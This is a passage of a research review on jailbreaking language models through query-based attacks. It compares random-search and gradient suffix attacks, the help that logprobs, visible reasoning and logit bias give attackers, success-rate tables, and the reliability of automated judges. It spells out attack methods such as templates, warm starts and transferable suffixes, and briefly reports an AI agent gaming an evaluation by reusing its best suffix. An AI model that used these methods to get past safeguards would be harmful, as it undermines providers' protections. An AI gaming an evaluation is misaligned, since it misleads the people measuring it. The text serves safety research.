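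With text alone, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and revealing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Visible reasoning therefore helped these attackers more than logits did, so an API that withholds every probability can still reveal a lot of useful information. The paper's conclusion says that the number needed for jailbreaks fell from "thousands of queries to tens", which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, also mentions thousands of tries with text alone.

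The experiments used two attacks that adapt to the model's replies. One, called PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. Kaneko and Baldwin call the other GCG, but the version they describe doesn't use gradients. It goes through the suffix from left to right, tries candidate tokens at each position and keeps the one that most favours compliant words over refusals. The attack gets the probabilities of these words from the logits when they are available and otherwise estimates them by sampling.

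This second attack closely resembles random search, so it is almost a direct test of replacing scores with samples. According to the paper, the attack tests every candidate token at each position, but 2,000 queries would cover only 2% of a 100,000-token vocabulary at a single position. Either the list of candidates was much shorter, or the query counts leave something out.

Text-only attacks needed about ten times as many queries as attacks with logits, a far smaller increase than the table of sampling requirements would suggest. The table gives the number of samples needed to rank two suffixes reliably, while the experiment only required an answer that the filter would flag. PAIR can learn from the wording of a refusal without estimating any probability. The limit of 2,000 queries may also have cut short the longest text-only attacks, which would make the increase look smaller. The experiment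 is evidence that attackers lose less than the table implies if they don't try to reconstruct the missing logprob.

Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the number of queries with the estimated leak. If the two are inversely proportional, a log-log plot has a slope of −1. The adaptive attacks had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 across the seven models. An attack that paraphrased the request and ignored the replies had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so the extra information helped only attackers who used it. They report that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 tests.

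The leak in these plots is the highest of three estimates, which the researchers computed after training a neural network to relate the signal to the attack's success. Logits or visible reasoning added about half a bit per query. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, the tenfold drop in queries from that extra half bit means that text alone leaked only about 0.06 bits per query.

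Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the leak and increased the number of queries, as did lowering the top-p threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. This fits the calculation for truncated sampling, in which rare tokens become harder or impossible to observe.

### An error in the lower bound

The query counts are measurements and don't depend on the theorem, which is wrong for yes-or-no targets such as jailbreak success. Suppose that T is equally likely to be yes or no, and that one reply reveals it exactly. The leak is one bit, and one query gives the attacker the answer with certainty. For a permitted error of 0.001, however, the formula gives a lower bound of log₂(1,000)/1 = 9.97, which means at least ten queries when one is enough.

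The mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality, a standard result about how much information a reliable guess requires. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the form for two equally likely answers. In bits, it is

$$I_{\text{total}}\ge 1-H_2(\varepsilon),\qquad H_2(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

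where H₂(ε) is the uncertainty left by a guess that is wrong with probability ε. At an error of 0.001, H₂ is 0.011, so the attacker needs 0.989 bits in total. This requirement never exceeds one bit, however small the permitted error. If each query leaks at most I bits, the correct bound is

$$N\ge\frac{1-H_2(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

which gives one query in the example.

Kaneko and Baldwin correctly start their proof with an inequality that amounts to H₂(ε) ≥ 1 − N·I for a target of this kind. They then note, also correctly, that H₂(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N·I ≥ log₂(1/ε). But these two inequalities imply only that N·I is greater than 1 − log₂(1/ε). At an error of 0.001, this lower bound is −8.97, which rules out nothing because it is negative. They kept the incorrect step in the version they published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

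The formula does hold for some targets. Identifying one of many possible strings takes many bits. At an error of 0.001, the paper's argument works if there are at least about 2,000 equally likely strings. The argument is therefore more plausible for extracting hidden instructions than for jailbreaks.

Even for yes-or-no questions, the formula has roughly the right form when each reply is only a weak clue. A few weak clues can mislead by chance, so greater certainty requires more of them, and the result of Pensia and colleagues contains the same factor of log(1/δ). They also note that applying Fano's inequality directly can give too low a minimum when the permitted error is small. But their result applies only when the evidence is weak, so it doesn't cover a reply that settles the question. It also leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't make Kaneko and Baldwin's formula an exact minimum.

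A second theorem in the paper gives an upper limit of the same form for an attacker who adds up the evidence from successive replies and stops when it is strong enough. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows how likely each reply would be under either answer. Its proof equates the mutual information with the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how strongly samples from one distribution count as evidence against another. By the inequalities in Scarlett and Cevher's guide, the mutual information is at most half that average. The upper limit still holds despite this error, but it is looser than necessary.

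A more basic difficulty is that the theorem describes guessing, whereas a jailbreak is a search. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as something that can be computed from the model's reply, so anyone who reads the reply and applies the same test knows whether the attempt worked. The attacker still has to find a prompt that works, and the theorem leaves out the queries needed for that search, which the measured query counts include.

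The error matters if providers use the formula to set limits, as MBZUAI's article suggests they could. With a leak of half a bit per query and a permitted error of 0.001, the formula gives a minimum of 20 queries for an attack, while the corrected bound gives only two. MBZUAI warns that the leak estimates are approximations and that a high theoretical minimum number of queries won't protect a service with a weak moderation filter. The measured query counts are a better guide, but they come from a few attacks on seven models, and a better attack could need fewer queries.

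## Experiments on open-weight models

Researchers who have a model's weights can read every token probability exactly and run the model without the filters a company might add. Differences in success rate then come from the attack or the model's training, so these experiments give the clearest evidence of what each part of a random-search attack adds. They can't show how often the attack would get past a deployed service, which may also screen requests and answers, limit queries or ban the user. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, left commercial models out of its tests partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

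### What each part of the attack added

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG in 2023. GPT-4 judged the responses. The Llama models received Meta's safety instructions, which make them harder to jailbreak. The table gives the success rate with the hand-written template alone, then with random search added, then with a warm start as well. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

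| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | – |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 100% | – | – |

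The template doesn't require token probabilities. On Phi-3-Mini, Vicuna-13B and Nemotron-4-340B, which had little safety training, the template alone accounted for almost all the successful jailbreaks, so hiding the probabilities would have given these models little protection. On the Llama models, the template never succeeded alone, so every successful jailbreak depended on the random search.

The template may have helped on the Llama models even though its success rate on its own was 0%. It may have raised the probability of "Sure" from minuscule to small, which would shorten the search without producing any harmful answers. The paper reports no search without a template, so its results can't separate the template's effect from the search's.

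On Llama-2-7B, random search without a warm start succeeded on 25 of the 50 requests (50%, though the paper's text gives 48%). GCG, which uses the model's gradients, had succeeded on 54%, only two more requests. Adding the warm start doubled random search's success rate. An attack that rephrases requests persuasively had reached 92% on the same model with ten tries per request, but only 46% with one.

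Random search broke Llama-3-8B completely without a warm start, even though the model is newer than Llama-2-7B. GCG does much worse on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, and Zhu and colleagues traced much of GCG's weakness to a target phrase that doesn't suit Llama-3. The random-search template may have avoided this problem because it was written to make the model open with a given phrase. A model's resistance to one suffix attack was a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

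Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true success rate on similar requests could be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. The differences in the middle of the table are less certain, but the jumps on the Llama models are far too large to be due to chance.

### A model trained to resist suffixes

The attack failed at first on R2D2, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Center for AI Safety. Its developers had used adversarial training, attacking the model with GCG as it trained and teaching it to refuse the attacking prompts. In their own tests, GCG then succeeded only 6% of the time.

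With their usual template, Andriushchenko and colleagues got the model to comply with four of the 50 requests, and with six after adding random search and a warm start. Under a simpler judge that checks for refusal phrases, the success rate fell from 18% to 12% with the search. They then switched to a differently structured prompt, which included an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This prompt succeeded on 45 requests without search, and random search succeeded on the other five.

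Their explanation is that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular format, a request followed by a suffix. The new prompt had a 0% success rate on Llama-2-7B until they added a search, so it wasn't simply a stronger prompt. Earlier tests had also shown signs of the weakness. Two attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the request had succeeded on R2D2 48% and 61% of the time, although with different requests and a different judge.

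A developer who tested R2D2 only with suffix attacks would have concluded that it was very safe. Random search alone couldn't have corrected this impression, because it changes a few tokens of a suffix at a time and never tries a new kind of prompt. People had to supply a new prompt format, which worked for 90% of the requests without using token probabilities.

### The same search with a different score

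In the 2024 competition, entrants looked for triggers planted in five Llama-2 models. The organisers had poisoned a small share of the human preference data used in training, so that a model would comply with any request followed by its trigger. They gave entrants a reward model, a separate model that rates how safe an answer is. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search to lower the average rating over a batch of requests, so their score came from the text of the answers and involved no target token.

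The ratings, summed over the five models, fell from 12.66 without a trigger to −30.22 with the triggers found by random search. The team's submitted entry scored slightly better because it also used gradients for some of the models. The runner-up reached −29.21, and the real triggers gave −37.48.

Random search can therefore work without logprobs if it has another score that improves gradually. But the competition was unusually favourable because the models had a planted weakness, and the researchers still needed the weights to narrow the vocabulary to a manageable list. An ordinary model that refuses every request in much the same words would probably give nearly constant ratings, so the search would have no way to pick out better candidates.

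### RAILS: searching without a template

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, removed the hand-written template and started from random tokens. In each iteration, their method, RAILS, makes 1,024 randomly changed copies of the suffix and keeps the one that scores best. The published pseudocode doesn't compare that copy with the current suffix, so the search can accept a slightly worse one. This may help it leave a dead end where the 2024 search would get stuck.

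RAILS also has a different score. Its target is a whole opening phrase, y₁ to yₙ, but a later token counts only once the model would write all the earlier ones by itself. The loss for the token at position k, where lower is better, is

$$\ell_k=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if greedy decoding departs from the target before position } k\\ -\log p(y_k\mid x,s,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

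Suppose the target is "Sure here is" and the limerick model gives "Sure" a probability of 10% but gives "Sorry" a higher one. The first token then has a loss of 2.30, and the other two have losses of 100 each, however probable they would be after "Sure". If a change makes "Sure" the most probable opening at 50%, its loss falls to 0.69, and the loss for "here" falls from 100 to its ordinary value. Until "Sure" becomes the most probable opening, this loss depends only on the probability of the first token, much like the score in the 2024 attack.

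The full score weights this loss at 90% and the usual average over all the target tokens at 10%. To compute that average, the attacker must know how probable "here" would be after "Sure", even when the model's own response starts with "Sorry". This is easy with the weights, but an attacker using an API would need prefilling as well as logprobs.

The last change is in how RAILS selects suffixes. It records every suffix it tries and, after the search, runs the model on the 50 with the lowest loss and another 50 from randomly chosen iterations. A classifier then selects up to 20 that produced harmful answers, and a second classifier judges the final test. Suffixes with the lowest loss are often near-copies of one another, so they tend to fail together. Adding suffixes from other stages of the search raised the success rate in validation from about 78% to 86%.

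### How RAILS compares with gradient methods

The tests used harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that also has its own judge. The figures for the older attacks come from other papers.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen-7B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 9.0% | 90.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Random search with template (2024) | 82.0% | 95.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
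| RAILS | 90.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nurlanov and colleagues say that RAILS consistently beats the older methods, but the 2024 attack has the higher success rate on Llama-3. The difference means little. Every RAILS rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 41, so the test set apparently had 41 requests, and each request changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 2024 attack's rates for the two Llama models aren't possible with 41 requests, so they must come from a different set.

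An experiment on Llama-2-7B compared GCG and RAILS more fairly by giving them the same suffix length and the same budget of 250,000 evaluations. Without the new loss and the selection step, RAILS succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The complete method reached 80%. Removing the new loss lowered this only to 77%, and allowing one final attempt instead of several lowered it to 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a classifier to help choose among the recorded suffixes.

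GCG had no such selection step, but an attacker could add one. GCG also records many suffixes as it runs, and some would probably succeed where the last one fails. The experiment shows that selection helps a great deal, but not that random search is a better attack than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier comparison, in which GCG got one answer per request while a rival attack got 392.

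It also does not show that the two are equally good at optimisation, which is what Nurlanov and colleagues suggest. *Claudini* tested how well attacks could force a model to produce ten random tokens. RAILS finished with an average loss of 13.01, slightly worse than the 2024 search and far worse than GCG's 4.43. On Llama-2-7B, the model used in the RAILS experiment, RAILS had a loss of 11.11 and GCG 4.15.

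### The cost of doing without a template

On Llama-2-7B, RAILS needed an average of 173 iterations of 1,024 evaluations each, or about 177,000 evaluations, to find its first successful suffix. It needed about 62,000 on Llama-3-8B and 12,000 on Vicuna-7B. With a template and a warm start, the 2024 attack took fewer than 200 evaluations for most requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is so large that the template and the warm start must account for much of it. Without them, the attack could be impractically expensive for someone who pays for each API query.

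The 2024 count leaves out the search that found the starting suffix. This hardly matters if one suffix is reused for dozens of requests, but it does matter when comparing attacks at equal compute. When *Claudini* had AI agents design new attacks under a fixed computing budget, one agent began starting each run from the best suffix of the previous run. *Claudini* classed this as gaming the evaluation, because it greatly improved the score on the request used for training but didn't help on the held-out test.

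The best suffix length also seems to depend on how many evaluations the search is allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues got their best results with 25 tokens when they allowed 1,000 rounds, whereas RAILS did best on Llama-2 with 40 to 60. Longer suffixes may have worked better for RAILS because it had hundreds of times as many evaluations to optimize the extra tokens, and its classifier could discard suffixes that made the model change the subject, which was one of the problems with long suffixes in 2024. This explanation is a guess, since the models and prompts also differed.

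### Suffixes that work on other models

RAILS can search for a single suffix that works on several models. It changes the suffix, tokenizes the text separately for each model, and sums the losses, with more weight on models that still refuse. This is difficult for gradient methods because each gradient is tied to one model's vocabulary. The resulting suffix can be tried on a closed model that reveals no probabilities.

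The main results are success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5% for GCG. These rates come from two different searches. The search on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen produced the GPT-3.5 and Gemini figures, but its suffixes worked on GPT-4 only 12.2% of the time. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised the GPT-4 rate to 22.0% but lowered the rates on GPT-3.5 to 61.0% and Gemini to 41.5%. An attacker would have to know in advance which combination of models suits the target, or try both.

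Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that a more varied group of source models consistently gives better transfer. This holds for Gemini, where Llama-2 alone gave 31.7% and the group of three gave 51.2%, but not for GPT-4, where Llama-2 alone gave 14.6%, slightly more than the group. They propose that transfer improves because searching on several models finds strings that different tokenisers split in similar ways. On average, 84.0% of a suffix's tokens stayed the same across tokenisers after a search on several models, compared with 81.1% after a search on one. This difference of about three points seems too small to explain much of the improvement.

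Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better than longer ones on the closed models but worse on Llama-2. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long suffixes fit the quirks of the model they were optimised on.

### Newer open models

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. Nurlanov and colleagues tested RAILS directly only on models from 2023 and 2024. *SALSA* (2026), another study of suffix attacks, still used Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B as its open-weight targets.

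Studies of newer models have mostly used other attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) evolved prompts against four generations of Google's open models. The success rate was 21.3% on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4, so newer models weren't always safer. The Gemma 4 result is encouraging, with no successes in the chemical and biological category, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a suffix search. Gemma 1 also looks fairly safe in this study, yet random search with a warm start had broken every request on a Gemma model of the same generation and size. Chance also had a large effect on the results. In the copyright category, three runs against Gemma 4 had success rates of 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

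*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) searched for suffixes with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. On Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate stayed below 20%, and meaningful suffixes worked better than meaningless ones. Qwen2.5-3B often complied without any suffix, and adding a short suffix often lowered the success rate slightly.

The strongest attacks on recent open models use gradients. *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It used each method to optimise a suffix on one harmful request, then tested that suffix on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method made the model classify 47.5% of them as safe, and a method designed by an AI agent reached 80%. As with RAILS, the suffix with the best score wasn't the most useful one. Among the three leading existing methods, the one with the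 lowest loss on the training request had the lowest success rate on the others, 30%.

These newer results indicate that suffix attacks in general still work on some recent models, at least for an attacker with the weights. They don't show how well a random search guided by logprobs would do on the best open models of 2026.

### The requests

AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers have had years to train their models on its requests or similar ones. A new model might reliably refuse these requests but still answer other harmful ones. *SALSA* also reports results on a second collection, which covers financial fraud and the manipulation of people more fully than AdvBench does.

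Some collections of test requests include ones that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that a large comparison of jailbreaks had used, and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Llama-2-7B answered 31% of the set without any attack. When the researchers sent each request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The comparison had reported 88% for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with a similar judge.

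On that set, then, a sophisticated attack did only slightly better than repeating the request. The same is unlikely to hold for the 50 AdvBench requests, which Llama-2-7B refused every time even with the template. But Andriushchenko and colleagues give no figure for repeating the prompt, so their results don't show how much better the search was.

Trying many suffixes can also make weak ones look effective. *SALSA* trains a small model to produce suffixes and counts an attack on a request as successful if any of 100 suffixes works. On Llama-2-13B, its success rate was 96% with 100 suffixes, 48% with 15 and 5% with one.

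### The judges

GPT-4 was a reasonable choice of judge in 2024. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts, and GPT-4 agreed with that vote most often, 88% of the time. A rule that looks for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless answers.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also checked their strongest attacks on ten models with three other judges. Llama-3-70B, like GPT-4, judged every attack successful, while the phrase rule gave rates of 90 to 98% and a safety classifier gave 86 to 98%. The conclusion that these models could be broken therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4. The success rates for weaker attacks vary more with the judge. With the template alone, Gemma-7B's rate was 20% according to GPT-4 and 46% according to the phrase rule. When the researchers combined the prompt that had worked on R2D2 with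 a search on Llama-2-7B, the same two judges gave 76% and 16%.

GPT-4 also decided when to stop the search, so it had many chances to produce a false positive. However, the researchers read all the answers themselves and found many false positives only for Claude 2.1. They also caution that an answer with a perfect score may be of little use to an attacker.

More recent work raises concerns about automated judges in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human ratings of 6,642 answers from attacks on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful (the paper's text reverses the percentages). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This selection was much harder than an ordinary test because it left out everything the first judge had considered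 safe, including nearly all the plain refusals. The study included GCG but not random search.

Judges can also distort comparisons between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for one model, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the other, the measured rate is 60%, and the second model looks considerably less safe. They suspect that meaningless suffixes cause more false alarms than other attacks, because a confused model may write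 something that sounds harmful but isn't.

Answers correctly judged harmful can still differ in quality. *SALSA* and an older suffix generator both jailbroke Mistral-7B on every request, so four researchers rated 20 successful answers from each on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers obtained with *SALSA* averaged 4.62 for relevance and 4.26 for harmfulness, compared with 3.62 and 3.79 for the older generator. Many of the older generator's successes had little to do with the request or contained little that anyone could act on.

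## Tests on deployed APIs that returned log-probabilities

Random search on a downloaded model can read the probability of any token. A company's API may list only the most likely tokens, their reported probabilities may vary from one query to the next, and the company can change what the API returns at any time. Researchers first had a good chance to try random search under these conditions after December 2023, when OpenAI began returning log-probabilities for its chat models.

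### OpenAI's models in 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests as for the open models. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge and, in brackets, the rates from the rule that looks for refusal phrases.

| Model | Template | Template alone | With search and warm start |
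|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | standard | 100% (90%) | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | standard | 28% (28%) | 96% (94%) |
| GPT-4o | standard | 0% (0%) | no figure |
| GPT-4o | custom | 72% (82%) | 100% (96%) |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without the search, so hiding the logprobs would not have stopped the attack. The researchers had written the template for this model, adjusting its rules one at a time to raise the success rate. Earlier attacks that didn't use the model's logprobs also had success rates between 60% and 94%.

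The GPT-4 Turbo results are the strongest evidence that the random search helps. The template alone worked on 14 of the 50 requests, and the full attack worked on 48. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the paper doesn't report how much of it came from the random search and how much from the warm start.

Some of the improvement may also have come from making more attempts. A search sends many versions of a prompt, and any of them may happen to work. If every request had an independent 28% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed on 96% of requests without any search. Real requests don't behave this way, because a model may refuse some of them every time, and repeated answers at a temperature of zero vary much less than independent draws. Even so, a comparison with the template sent many times would have been useful, more so than for the Llama models,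 where the template alone never worked.

The comparison with text-only attacks is also uncertain. The best earlier result on GPT-4 Turbo was a 59% success rate, for prompts that one language model had refined by attacking another, but that test used different requests and a different judge. On the original GPT-4, an attack that rephrases requests persuasively had reached 92% with ten tries per request. Logprobs may therefore have given attackers a smaller advantage than the jump from 28% to 96% suggests.

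GPT-4o, the newest of the three, refused every request in the standard template, and adding random search didn't raise the success rate significantly. The template also scored 0% on Llama-3-8B, but adding random search there succeeded every time. A template's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether adding random search will help. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two models. The template may have left "Sure" too improbable on GPT-4o for the search to make much progress, or the API's limits may have interfered.

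The researchers then wrote a custom template for GPT-4o and divided it between the system message, where developers normally put their instructions, and the user's message. The template alone worked on 36 of the 50 requests, and the search and warm start added the other 14. By the phrase rule, the template alone worked on 41, and the search and warm start added seven.

Logprobs contributed more to the result than the search's share suggests, because the researchers also used them to refine the custom template by hand on a single example. The 72% therefore doesn't measure what an attacker would get from text alone. Two wordings can both produce a refusal even though one makes "Sure" a hundred times more likely, and a person editing the prompt, like the search, can use the logprob to tell which to keep. A skilled person might have found an equally good template by reading refusals, but nobody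 tested this, so the GPT-4o results can't show how much the attack would have lost without logprobs.

### A list of 20 tokens

The API returned logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the last token on the limerick model's list has a probability of 0.0001. A change that raises "Sure" from 0.00002 to 0.00008 makes it four times as likely, but the attacker can't detect this because "Sure" is still off the list. The search has no more guidance than it would with greedy decoding until a change brings "Sure" onto the list.

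The threshold is much lower than with greedy decoding, though, because "Sure" only has to rank in the top 20 instead of first. A token missing from the list must have a probability below 4.8%, since the 20 listed tokens are each at least as likely and the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. With a list of five tokens, the limit is 16.7%.

A top-20 list can include tokens with very small probabilities, because a model that is nearly certain of its first token would almost never write the other 19. On the school mathematics problems described earlier, Gemma4-31B-it gave its 20th most likely opening token an average probability of 0.000000322. Someone sampling at a temperature of 1 would need more than nine million answers for a 95% chance of seeing a token that rare, whereas a top-20 list would show its logprob after one query. The list would show equally rare tokens for a model that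 is equally certain of its refusals, although those tokens might be other ways of refusing.

Andriushchenko and colleagues did not consider the limit critical, because a suitable prompt can often bring "Sure" into the top 20 tokens. Even if the template never produces a harmful answer, it may make the target token visible so that the search can start. A text-only API would not show that this had happened.

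### Noise in the returned logprobs

The researchers had more trouble with randomness. They sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, an API setting meant to make results repeatable. The logprob of the first response token should have been the same every time, but it varied. A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the model's probabilities can still vary between runs.

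This matters because random search accepts even the smallest rise in the score. If J(s) is the true score of suffix s, the attacker sees

$$\tilde J(s)=J(s)+\varepsilon$$

where ε is an error that differs from query to query. The search can then keep a harmful change that got a lucky reading and reject a useful one that got an unlucky reading.

In an invented example, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. In each round, the attacker takes new readings for the current suffix and the changed one, and keeps the change if the changed suffix has the higher reading.

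| True effect of the change on "Sure" | Change in logprob | Chance that the search keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability halves | −0.69 | 0.7% |
| Probability falls by about 10% | −0.10 | 36% |
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| Probability rises by about 10% | +0.10 | 64% |
| Probability doubles | +0.69 | 99.3% |

The search still detects large improvements almost every time, but for small ones its accuracy is not much better than chance. It can therefore progress well while large improvements are available and then have difficulty refining the result.

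An attacker could save queries by storing the current suffix's score instead of measuring it again, but the stored score is the highest reading so far and is therefore probably inflated by random error. In the same example, after 100 changes with no real effect, the stored score would be about 0.5 too high. A change that truly raised the logprob by 0.1 would then beat it only about 3% of the time, and even a change that doubled the probability would fail about one time in five. The search could appear to have run out of improvements only because the stored score was too high.

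An attacker can reduce these errors by repeating each query and averaging the readings. With errors of this size, it would take about 55 readings per suffix to detect a 10% rise in probability as reliably as in the earlier sampling calculations. The search would then need many more queries, but still far fewer than the roughly 13 million answers per suffix that an attacker with only sampled text would need at a probability of 0.0001.

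Andriushchenko and colleagues found that randomness in the returned log-probabilities made random search less effective, but that the search still largely succeeded. They don't report results with stable log-probabilities, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Rounding may also hide small improvements. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which number format a model uses from the 20 logprobs that one query returns. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the logit of "Sure" lay in that range, a change to the suffix could raise it only in steps of 0.125, each of which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.13. A search that relies on many tiny improvements would lose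 some of them to rounding. It is unclear whether this affected the attack on GPT-4o, because the size of its logits isn't public.

### The logit-bias episode

For a few months, attackers could use logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens, to get round the limit on how many logprobs the API listed. Several groups of researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that logit bias could reveal the probabilities of tokens that an API didn't list.

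*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, November 2023) showed that a model's next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the text before them. The researchers used Llama-2-7B's probabilities to recover prompts that a service would hide from its users, and reconstructed 27% of them exactly. They also showed that someone who could set the logit bias could work out the full set of probabilities from an API that returned none of them. They tested this on Llama-2 rather than on a commercial API.

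Commercial services had the same weakness. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to copy the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a measure of its size that OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed that the width was correct.

According to their blog post of the same title (2024), they had a working attack in November 2023 and told the affected companies in December. After a standard 90-day waiting period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted using logit bias together with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

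The companies made these changes to protect their models' weights, but OpenAI's change also disabled two jailbreaks published in February 2024. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) combined the leaked probabilities with an open model that suggested which prompt changes to try. It jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo 74% of the time with at most 25,000 queries per attack. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) also used logit bias to score prompts on OpenAI's models. Within weeks of publication, the returned logprobs no longer reflected the bias, and Hayase and colleagues added a note that their technique was obsolete, at least for OpenAI.

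Closing the leak stopped two published attacks on OpenAI's models, but the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues still worked because it needed less information. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* scored a whole target phrase, which took a separate query for each token, and had to recover the probability of any token that wasn't on the list. Random search with the single target token "Sure" needs only one logprob per round, and the template can put that token on the list without logit bias.

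In a later test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hand-written template succeeded on all 50 requests without any search. That test may have used different requests and judges from PAL's, but the result suggests that neither logit bias nor logprobs were necessary to jailbreak the model.

A provider that hides logprobs but still offers logit bias reveals some information about the logprobs. Carlini and colleagues' attack still worked with logit bias alone, though they estimated that it was ten times cheaper when the API offered both. They considered several defenses, all of which have drawbacks. Removing logit bias would end its legitimate uses, and adding noise to the probabilities would make them less useful to everyone. Limiting queries would require the provider to track what each user has asked, and an attacker could open more accounts. They expected it to be difficult to hide the information completely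 in the long run, because users want it and attackers can find other ways to infer it.

### Later attacks that used logprobs

*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used the top five logprobs to steer the answers of two Google models from 2025. The answers got average harmfulness ratings of 2.52 out of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used returned logprobs. Its attack avoided a refusal on 75.2% of AdvBench requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, but on only 18.7% with GPT-4o, from 2024.

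Both attacks influence the choice of tokens while the model writes its answer, rather than searching for a suffix. They show that logprobs can help an attacker in other ways, but not that random search still works. Some of their measures of success are also lenient. On a stricter scale that rewards useful detail, the rating for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 3.19. Qian and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but a judge model rated the GPT-4o answers on AdvBench an average of 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few of them can have been seriously harmful.

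Simpler attacks got lower ratings on Gemini Pro than on Gemini Flash, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Pro's stronger safety training, yet the attack that used logprobs did much better on Pro. They argue that this attack draws on what the model knows, so it can extract more from a more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a model that refuses ordinary jailbreaks may still be unsafe if its API returns logprobs.

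### Why these tests are hard to repeat

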